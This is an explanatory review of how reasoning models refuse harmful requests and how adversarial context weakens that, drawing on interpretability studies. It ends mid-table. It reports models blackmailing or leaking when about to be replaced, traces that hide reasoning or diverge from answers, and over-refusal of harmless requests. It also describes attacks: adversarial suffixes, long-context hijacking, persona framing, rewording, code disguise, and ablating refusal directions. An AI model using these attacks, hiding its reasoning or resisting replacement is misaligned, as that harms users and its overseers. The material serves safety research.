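# Safety reasoning in reasoning models and how adversarial context weakens it

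## How reasoning models refuse, and how their internals are measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) popularized the design. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as one for help forging a passport, and they train many reasoning models to work out in the trace whether a request is harmful. Adversarial context, meaning text that someone places around or before a request, can lead a model to comply where it would otherwise refuse. To find out why, researchers measure what happens inside the model between the request and the refusal.

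### Where a refusal can happen

A chat model that writes no chain of thought has to decide whether to refuse at the boundary between the user's prompt and its response, because its first word ("Sorry" or "Sure") is already part of the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a reasoning model can decide before its reasoning trace begins, at any sentence within the trace, or only at the step from the trace to the answer.

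The four models in their study appear throughout this literature, but they were trained differently. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are small models (8 and 7 billion parameters) that learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Neither has any documented safety training of its own. Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger model in its family. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, received explicit safety training through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written safety policies in its trace and reason over them. Because of these differences, a result from one model may well not hold in another.

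Most internal measurements come from open models of roughly this size, because anyone can download and inspect them. The leading commercial systems keep their internals private, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also do not show their unaltered reasoning.

### One request, followed through the model

Suppose a user types "Help me forge a passport." The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence has perhaps six, counting the full stop. The software around the model adds a few fixed tokens, called the chat template, to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of a few dozen layers.

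Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. With *h* for the vector, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

*h*(after) = *h*(before) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions through many attention heads that run in parallel. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head as reading from the residual stream at earlier tokens and writing the result to the current one. How much the head takes from each token depends on its attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one.

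At the last template token, for instance, one head might put a weight of 0.5 on "forge", 0.3 on "passport" and 0.2 on everything else. It mixes what it reads from each position in those proportions and adds the result to the last position. That position started as formatting but now carries information about forgery. Since the weights sum to one, a head that puts more weight on other text has less left for "forge".

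After the final layer, the model turns the last vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A reasoning model produces its trace first, and each trace token is available to attention as soon as it is appended. When the answer begins, hundreds of tokens later, the attention heads can draw on both the request and the trace. The trace could change the model's decision this way, and so could text that someone else has put into the context.

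### Directions and projections

The vector at a given layer and position is an activation, and no one can read off its thousands of numbers what it is about. The usual way in is to compare averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

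*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result, *r*, is a direction, meaning a vector along which the two groups differ. Dividing *r* by its length gives a direction of length one, *r̂*. Projecting an activation *x* onto *r̂* means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, *r̂* · *x*. The resulting number measures how far *x* extends along the direction. Arditi and colleagues repeated the subtraction at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the direction that worked best on another 32 instructions of each kind.

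In a two-dimensional example, two harmful requests have the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so *r* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests project to 8.0 and 7.6, and the harmless ones to 3.0 and 2.6. A new request with the activation (5, 5) projects to 7.0, which is near the harmful group.

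The meaning of such a direction depends on the groups used to compute it. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared cases that the model consistently refused with cases that it consistently answered. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones. Because a chat model refuses nearly all harmful instructions and answers nearly all harmless ones, this second comparison does not separate harm recognition (an internal state that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones) from a signal to refuse. Later work has tried to separate them.

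### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. It may also consist of a weight for each number in the vector and a threshold, but its weights come from fitting labelled examples instead of from a subtraction, so the two methods can produce different weights. In the toy case, a probe trained to find the widest gap between the groups would have weights of (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0.6, 0.8), because the two coordinates add up to 11 for both harmful requests and 4 for both harmless ones.

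A common score for probes is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the toy example gives a perfect 1. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the activation at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 across four open reasoning models. To check whether the probe had just picked up a telltale opening word, they trained a second probe that saw only which word that first token was. It did little better than guessing.

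Even a well-controlled probe shows only that an activation contains the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that later computation may not use that information, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property of interest. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening.

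### Ablation, steering and restoration

Ablation removes a direction or a component while the model runs. For a direction, the operation is

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*.

The request at (5, 5) projects to 7.0, so ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which projects to zero. If the model now stops refusing, refusal depended on that direction. But the harmless requests project to about 2.8 on average, not to zero, so ablation has moved the activation to where no ordinary request lies. This can cause side effects, so researchers have to check whether the model still writes sense. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a second, redundant route may be sustaining the behaviour.

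Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead. Adding *r* to the harmless activation (3, 1) gives (6, 5), the same activation as one of the harmful requests. If the model then refuses the harmless request, adding the direction is enough to cause refusal. Subtracting *r* moves the activation the opposite way.

Restoration adds back a signal that something has already weakened. Suppose surrounding text shifts the activation for the forgery request from (5, 5) to (4.3, 2.4), so that its projection falls from 7.0 to 4.5 and the model complies. Adding 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) brings the projection back to 7.0. If the model then refuses, the loss of that signal probably contributed to its compliance. The activation is now (5.8, 4.4) rather than (5, 5), because restoration corrects only the projection and leaves the other changes made by the surrounding text. Researchers can also copy the missing component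 from a run in which the model refused, a technique called activation patching.

### Two ways to be wrong

All these experiments end by counting refusals, which requires two measures. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, and papers use the term even when no attack is involved. Over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Ri and colleagues describe the two rates as in tension, and an example with ten invented requests shows why either one alone is useless.

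| Request | Kind | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a passport | harmful | refuses | refuses |
| Trick staff out of their passwords | harmful | refuses | complies |
| Secretly track an ex-partner's phone | harmful | refuses | refuses |
| Sell stolen card numbers | harmful | refuses | refuses |
| Poison a neighbour's dog | harmful | refuses | refuses |
| Renew a passport | harmless | refuses | complies |
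| Kill a frozen process on a laptop | harmless | refuses | complies |
| Explain how vaccines work | harmless | refuses | complies |
| List garden plants that are toxic to dogs | harmless | refuses | refuses |
| Bake a rhubarb crumble | harmless | refuses | complies |

Model A complies with none of the five harmful requests and Model B complies with one, so their attack success rates are 0% and 20%. But A also refuses all five harmless requests, an over-refusal rate of 100%, while B refuses one of the five. A is useless because it refuses every request, yet a paper that reported only attack success rates would rank it above B.

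*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports over-refusal rates with and without a safeguard that switches on only when a detector fires. The detector fired on none of 100 harmless but risky-sounding prompts, so the rates stayed at 32% for RWKV-6 and 3% for Zamba2. Reporting only the change would have hidden that RWKV-6 already refused about a third of these prompts without the safeguard.

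Refusals are harder to identify in reasoning models than in older chat models, which refused in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" that a program could search for. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Qwen 3 opens its trace with "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, and simple rules may find no sign of a refusal in the first thousand tokens. *First Token Matters* (2026) found the same pattern inside a model by reading off which words each layer favoured. The deepest layers pushed words like "Sorry" down the ranking even in runs that ended in a refusal.

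Phrase lists now detect refusals poorly. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by hand and found that a phrase list caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier (a model that judges other models' output) caught 84%. Ri and colleagues take a vote among four such classifiers. Yamaguchi and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal as 0 and any other answer up to 1 according to how specific and convincing it is. StrongREJECT can handle a case that the other methods get wrong, in which a small model agrees to help but produces nothing useful. Because papers measure refusal differently, their attack success rates are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

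### The refusal direction of 2024

Arditi and colleagues combined these tools in June 2024, and most later work on refusal builds on their result or disputes it. They studied 13 open chat models, none of them reasoning models, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that affected refusal. When they ablated it at every layer and every token, the models largely stopped refusing a standard set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions as well. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

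The size of the effect varied between models. On 159 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench, Qwen 7B went from complying with 7% to complying with 79% once its weights could no longer write to the direction. Llama 2 7B went from 0% to only 23%, but the altered model reached 80% without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. So in that model, some of the resistance came from the system prompt. General ability hardly changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics moved by less than two points. Truthfulness scores dropped by up to 3.5 points.

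The same paper includes an early test of adversarial context. Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 1.8B Chat 128 harmful requests in three versions, which were plain, followed by an adversarial suffix (a string of text that suppresses refusal), and followed by a random string of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong in the plain and random versions but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the suffix. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The random string rules out added text alone as the cause, but the experiment covered only one small model and one suffix.

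The paper's experiments have held up better than its title's claim of a "single" direction. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and conceded that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Barez and colleagues add that other directions may also control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which suggests a shared core. The 2024 direction therefore seems to be a very effective way to control refusal in chat models, but probably not the whole mechanism.

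Studies disagree on whether the finding extends to reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues raised harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested by ablating one direction, though less reliably than in chat models. But *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, one of those four models, no single direction removes refusal while leaving the output coherent.

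## What counts as a safety reasoning pathway

A direction that controls refusal may have little to do with judging harm. The one that Arditi and colleagues found could, after all, make a model refuse to talk about yoga. To ask whether a model refuses a request because the request is harmful, researchers need an account of the whole route from request to refusal. That route is the safety reasoning pathway, a causal chain with four links:

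1. Reading: the model takes in what the request asks for.
2. Harm recognition: the model forms an internal state that distinguishes this request from harmless ones.
3. Decision: the model settles on refusing, in its activations or in a sentence of the trace.
4. Control: the decision determines the answer.

Since the chain is causal, each link has to depend on the one before it. If a user changes "forge" to "renew" in the passport request, the model should no longer recognize harm, so it should decide to comply and then answer because of that decision. If a researcher removes the model's recognition of harm but leaves the word "forge", the model should also comply. If it still refuses, it has either another reason to refuse or a second way of recognizing the harm.

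The definition does not require a model to make its safety decision inside the trace, and developers disagree about where that should happen. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to reason through the decision in the trace. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead starts from the view that writing a trace suppresses a model's ability to judge safety. Its method adds a small layer that reads the model's activations before the trace begins, and a separate classifier guides that layer. Training adjusts the model until those activations carry the risk signal. A model trained either way could have all four links.

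### Text, signal and components

Researchers look for the safety reasoning pathway in three places. They use terms such as "risk awareness", "safety awareness" and "refusal intention" for what they find there, but the things these terms describe differ more than their similar names suggest.

The easiest safety reasoning to find is text in the trace about harm, law or policy, but counting it requires deciding which sentences qualify. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a trace into risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy, and checks whether the model shows awareness of the risk. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as safety-aware only if it recognises the harm and uses that recognition to refuse, stop or turn to something safer. A trace that calls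 forgery illegal and then plans the forgery meets only the first standard.

A signal is a number computed from activations, such as a projection onto a direction or the output of a probe. Components are the parts of the model that perform its computations, such as attention heads. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) searched for components by feeding a refusal probe the isolated output of one head at a time, taken at the end of the trace. A small fraction of the heads pushed the probe's output strongly away from refusal.

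Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to open every trace with "Let me check whether this is allowed." The sentence appears whether the user asks for a rhubarb crumble recipe or a forged passport, so it carries no information about harm, and the model may not have learned to detect harm at all.

A signal can exist before the model writes any text. Ri and colleagues trained a probe that predicted refusal from the first token of the trace, before the model had written anything about harm. But a probe can detect information that no component of the model uses, and that may be the case here.

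A model's components stay in place whatever the request. An attention head that carries information about harm from the request to the answer is still there even when the request is harmless, such as one for a crumble recipe. Similarly, when Arditi and colleagues tested an adversarial suffix, the heads that contribute to the refusal direction remained in place while the signal along that direction weakened.

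A reasoning trace can also differ in safety from the answer that follows it. Zhou and colleagues gave five open models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT set, with no attack, and judged the trace and the answer separately. One was safe and the other unsafe in 24% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 26% from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same family. The rate was 6% for Gemma4-8B, 3% for a distilled Qwen3-8B and zero for GPT-OSS-20B. More often, the trace leaned toward compliance and the answer refused, but the reverse also happened. They call this "deceptive" alignment, although a mismatch does not show any intent to deceive.

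### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment, the training method behind o1 and OpenAI's other o-series models, is the clearest attempt to build a safety reasoning pathway on purpose. Earlier methods, such as Constitutional AI, also started from written rules. In Constitutional AI, an AI model uses the rules to label training data, but the model in training learns only from the labels and has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that the newer method trains the model to include the content of the rules in its reasoning.

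OpenAI starts with a reasoning model it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. In the supervised stage, each training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has a written policy. For "Help me forge a passport", the developers would show the model the request and the policy on illicit behaviour, then have it write a trace and an answer. A judge model that can also see the policy filters out bad examples. The developers then remove the policy from the remaining prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples. The traces still refer to the policy, so the model has to recall it to reproduce them.

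In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own responses, and a judge with access to the policy scores them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the later version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is their product:

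*r* = *h* × *s*.

A detailed guide to forging passports might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0.9 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal might receive a reward of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal that explains how to replace a lost passport 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Both reward models receive the request and the final answer but not the trace. There is good reason to leave the trace out of the grading because, as *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* explains, training a model not to write down bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

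OpenAI's published example from o1 shows the intended result. A user encodes a request for help in avoiding the police. In the trace, o1 decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, reviews the relevant policy and concludes that it has to refuse, which it then does. All four links seem to be written out, but whether the computation has the same structure depends on what the method assumes about the trace.

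One assumption is that the answer depends on the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, among other models, by generating five traces for each of 1,946 requests and then five answers from each trace. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance scores, which run from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 among answers from the same trace, partly because this model refuses so consistently anyway. The result also does not show that the trace's sentences about policy determined the answers. If the model had decided earlier and the trace merely recorded that decision, the scores would vary just as little.

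The method also assumes that a model that learns to write policy reasoning will learn to act on it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the traces of other reasoning models. These students learned the reasoning patterns but still gave unsafe answers, often accompanied by reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, a large share of the requests that had received an unsafe answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. Unsafe responses were also closer than safe ones to the student's behaviour before this training, in both token probabilities and activations. The students seem to have learned a safety reasoning pathway that they use only some of the time. OpenAI's models may do better, because they learn from traces written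 by a model of their own kind.

Leaving the trace out of the grading may not keep it honest either. In *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, the researchers gave a model a puzzle that it could pass only by cheating, and penalised it for mentioning the cheating in its output. They found that this pressure on the output can obscure the trace as well, even though their judge never saw the trace. Zhou and colleagues likewise suspect that rewarding only answers causes the mismatches they measured. That cannot be the direct cause in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had no reinforcement learning of its own, but the model may have learned the mismatch from its teacher's traces.

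*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt deliberative alignment on Qwen 3.6-27B and ran its two stages separately. It measured how often the model, playing an email agent about to be replaced, resorted to blackmail, leaking or murder in simulated scenarios. The rate was 79.1% before training, 11.6% after supervised training alone and 25.1% after reinforcement learning alone. The reinforcement learning version never had to imitate traces that cited the rules, and its judge saw only its answers. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require teaching the model to recite policy, although the supervised version did better. A model can evidently behave much better without the pathway that deliberative alignment is meant to build.

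### Five invented models

Five invented models help to test the definition.

| Model | Reading | Harm recognition | Decision | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | unused | unused or absent | none | none |
| Refuses on keywords | single words | absent | yes | yes |
| Decides first, writes reasons afterwards | yes | yes | yes, before the trace | yes, without the trace |
| Has two routes to refusal | yes | yes | yes, on both routes | yes, by either route |
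| Recognises harm and helps anyway | yes | yes | absent, or lost before the answer | none |

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but no safety reasoning pathway. It still refuses when "forge" is changed to "renew" in a request. A probe might find harm recognition in its activations, left over from earlier training, but its refusals do not depend on that recognition.

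A model that refuses requests containing certain keywords won't explain how to kill a frozen process, but it will help anyone who can describe a forgery without using the word. Its decision controls the answer, but is triggered by a word when it should be triggered by harm. In practice, it can be hard to tell which of these a model is responding to. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's o3, which was trained with deliberative alignment, answered a technical question in full but refused a reworded version that asked for the same information. In the published excerpts, only the trace for the refused version discusses policy. Wording is evidence of what the user intends, which could justify treating the two requests differently. But if the information itself is harmful, o3 missed the harm when it answered. Yuan and colleagues blame training that centres on the user's intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI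 moved to judging the safety of the output, which lets the model give only general, high-level guidance as an alternative to answering in full or refusing.

The model that decides first has all four links, but its trace is not one of them. Rewriting the trace would leave the answer unchanged, so anyone who monitors it is reading only a commentary. Something similar can happen in guard models, which screen requests or responses for other systems. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, its guard model generally judged as well or better when it gave its verdict before its explanation. The trace can still affect the answer after an early decision, though. A model might decide at once, write "I have to refuse this", and then rely on that sentence when it starts the answer. Rewriting the trace would then change the answer, even though the trace did not produce the decision.

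A model could have two routes to refusal, one through the trace and one straight from the request to the answer. Removing only one would change nothing, as with the redundant routes that Barez and colleagues warn about. Removing both would make the model comply, and restoring either one would bring back the refusal. The earlier requirement that erasing a link should change the outcome should therefore apply when the other routes are switched off. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their own ablations face a related problem, because language models can repair themselves when a researcher disables a part.

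A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still help. Mao and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model distilled from it and three sizes of Qwen3. They report that models recognised 94.2% of harmful requests, but 52.3% of the outputs were still harmful. Models often reason their way to compliance, for instance by assuming that a warning will make the answer safe.

The output of such a model doesn't show whether it never decided to refuse or decided to refuse and then failed to act on it. This is hard to tell from the model's internal activity, too. In poorly aligned reasoning models, Yin and colleagues found a "refusal cliff", where a probe's refusal score stays high during the trace and drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The drop could mean that the model lost a decision to refuse, or the high score may have reflected only harm recognition and the model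 never decided to refuse. The probe can't separate these explanations because they trained it on refusals of harmful requests and answers from an ordinary chat dataset, so every refusal in its training data was also a case of harm.

### How context can break each link

Adversarial context can break any of the four links in the pathway. The user sees the same compliance whichever link breaks, but different parts of the pathway remain intact.

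Hiding the harm in a request interferes with how the model reads it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares harmful requests stated explicitly in the context with ones the model has to piece together from it. On 520 requests, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2 all responded safely more often when the request was explicit, and the gap widened as the context grew to 64,000 tokens. In such cases, the rest of the pathway may still work but never receive the request that would trigger it.

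Context can also weaken the signal, so that the model reads the request but only faintly recognizes the harm. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B affects whether the model complies. Ablating this direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. These effects are far cleaner than those Yamaguchi and colleagues found in their four models. As harmless reasoning in the context grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the projection onto this direction shrank for harmful requests and barely moved for harmless ones. This direction, like the one from 2024, does not separate harm from refusal, so either the model's recognition of harm or only its tendency to refuse may have faded.

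Adversarial context can replace the model's decision with a false conclusion by including text that looks like the model's own reasoning and leads towards compliance. The model may continue from that text even if it still recognises the harm. Zhou and colleagues forced the trace to open with such text. In the distilled Qwen3-8B, the share of traces with safety-aware reasoning fell from 91% to 53%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99% to 88%. Many answers were therefore safe even though the trace lacked safety-aware reasoning, which suggests that this model can also refuse without depending on the trace.

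Finally, the decision can fail to reach the answer. If the refusal cliff reflects a lost decision, the loss happens at the fixed tokens that close the trace, where the attention heads that suppress refusal act. When Yin and colleagues ablated 3% of the attention heads, chosen for how strongly they suppressed refusal, the attack success rate of poorly aligned models fell below 10%. The cliff appears on plain harmful requests, without any attack, but context that drew more of those heads' attention could presumably deepen it. Better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff.

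## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

As with the refusal cliff, counting refusals doesn't show why a model stopped refusing. The model may have lost its internal representation of harm, or it may still have one that no longer affects the answer. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these failures call for opposite remedies: more or better safety data if the representation is lost, or a repair to whatever reads it if it remains. The paper used a probe to try to tell the two apart, but withdrew the result.

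To separate harm recognition from the refusal signal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such requests to study chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They had noticed that a chat model refuses far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At both positions, attention can draw on the whole request.

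They built two reference groups from correct behaviour: harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Then they checked which group the model's mistakes resembled. Model B, from the table of ten invented requests, made one mistake of each kind. If it followed the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found, its activations would look like this:

| Request | Model B | Nearer group at the end of the request | Nearer group at the end of the template |
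|---|---|---|---|
| Trick staff out of their passwords | complies | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| List garden plants that are toxic to dogs | refuses | answered harmless | refused harmful |

Activations tend to group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model is about to refuse at the end of the template. There are exceptions, but this pattern is what one would expect if the model represents harm first and its response to harm a few tokens later. Among the neighbouring positions they checked, Zhao and colleagues found the grouping by harm only at the last token of the request.

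### Steering along each direction

The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction comes from the end of the template. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone were not evidence that the two directions do different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", so the correct answer for a harmless request was "No", a word that usually appears in refusals.

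| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict both from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe. Adding the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" whatever the request, even when that meant calling a harmful request safe. If the refusal direction had carried information about harm, adding it should have made "Certainly", the answer that meant harmful, more likely.

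This result also casts doubt on the refusal direction's name. In the comments under an online summary of the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that a model that replies "No" has answered the question rather than refused. The researchers conceded that the name describes what the direction usually does, and that the direction may simply trigger words the model has learned to refuse with. They left open whether models represent declining to answer as a concept. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a separate state for harm than of one for the decision to refuse, which may be little more than a preference for certain opening words.

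### How far apart the directions lie

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two directions are. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Moving an activation along one direction doesn't change its projection onto a perpendicular one. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a similarity of about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular. They are probably still related, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

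In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked around layer 12 of 32 and was lowest in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it had no middle-layer peak and stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most layers. A comparison of five model families, at one selected layer each, found the cleanest separation in Llama and Gemma and more overlap in Mistral and Qwen. The overlap in Qwen is hard to reconcile with its low similarity values.

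Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only the token position. A low similarity between the directions shows that the two positions encode the difference between those prompts differently. It doesn't show by itself that one direction represents harm and the other refusal. The evidence for those labels still comes from the misjudged requests and the steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

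### Three classes of attack

With harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other, the two directions span a plane, and every prompt has a place on it. Plain harmful requests score high on both axes and harmless ones low on both. Chua and colleagues placed successful attacks of three classes on this plane, with one attack to represent each. Persona framing gives the model a character to play, rewording restates the request so that it sounds innocent, and disguise as code presents it as a programming task. For Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27, the results were:

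| Prompt | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high | high on both |
| Persona framing | high | low | high on both |
| Rewording | below harmless requests | raised | high on both |
| Disguise as code | near harmless requests | near harmless requests | weaker, but distinct from harmless |

Under persona framing, the model seems to recognise the harm without deciding to refuse. Rewording the request removes the harmfulness signal, and disguising it as code removes both the harmfulness and refusal signals. The pattern in the harmfulness readings extended beyond layer 27. Persona prompts kept a clear harmfulness signal from layer 12 to layer 28, the signal for reworded prompts was negative in nearly every layer, and prompts disguised as code stayed near zero throughout.

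Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their conclusion doesn't fit the reworded requests, which raised it and still got the model to comply. So in this model, a raised refusal signal is not always enough for a refusal.

The pattern is less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B. One appendix places both persona framing and rewording at moderate to high values on both axes, while another reports that rewording made the harmfulness signal negative in Qwen as well. Only prompts disguised as code are grouped with the harmless prompts in both models. Rewording also does not always hide harm. When Zhao and colleagues classified prompts by their harmfulness signal in Qwen2, they caught 75% of harmful requests rewritten to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The evidence for a division into three mechanisms therefore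 comes from one 8-billion-parameter chat model and three attacks.

### Recognition during the answer

The last column of the table shows harm recognition returning as the model writes. To measure this, Chua and colleagues computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. The new harmfulness direction runs from harmless answers to harmful ones, and the new refusal direction runs from harmful answers to refusals. They obtained the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction. Under persona framing and rewording, both signals returned about as strongly as in other harmful answers. When requests were disguised as code, the harmfulness signal returned only moderately, and in Llama the refusal signal turned negative in the late layers.

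Some of this recovery is unsurprising, because by that stage the model is processing its own harmful text, which may be far more explicit than the request. The measurement also uses the token at which each class of prompt gives its strongest signal. This favours high readings, although readings for harmless answers stayed low under the same rule.

The directions have a further oddity. Their similarity at layer 27 is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. With *v* for the harmfulness direction, a positive similarity means that

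*v* · (mean refusal − mean harmful answer) > 0,

so the average refusal projects further along the "harmfulness" direction than the average harmful answer does. Refusals do tend to discuss harm, which may explain it. But a direction on which refusals outscore harmful answers can't be measuring only how harmful the text is.

Chua and colleagues say that recognition returns too late to change the model's course. They infer this from the model carrying on, and did not test it by varying the timing, though they later trained models in which the two signals rise together. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) offers a partial test in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, using an attack that supplies the start of the answer. A monitor that read the harm direction flagged every attacked harmful prompt and no harmless ones. Adding the direction throughout the response restored refusal on 71–83% of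 harmful prompts in the best settings, so a strong enough intervention can still change the outcome after the answer has begun. However, the same settings made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless prompts. Those refusals are hard to interpret, because adding a harm signal to a harmless prompt should cause a refusal if the direction really represents harm. The results do show that a signal can detect harmful prompts very accurately and still be a poor way to restore selective refusal.

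### Separate weights for writing harmful answers

A model that recognises harm and complies must also be able to write the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights responsible for this ability. They pruned the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, permanently setting chosen weights to zero.

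To choose the weights, they collected 412 harmful requests with harmful answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. For each answer they computed the loss *L*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. Each weight *W* then received the score

*I* = *W* × (∂*L*/∂*W*), averaged over the answers.

Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −*I*. If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, its score *I* is −0.1. Removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. The weights with the most negative scores help most with harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues pruned these weights, except any that also mattered for 412 ordinary instructions. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

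| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
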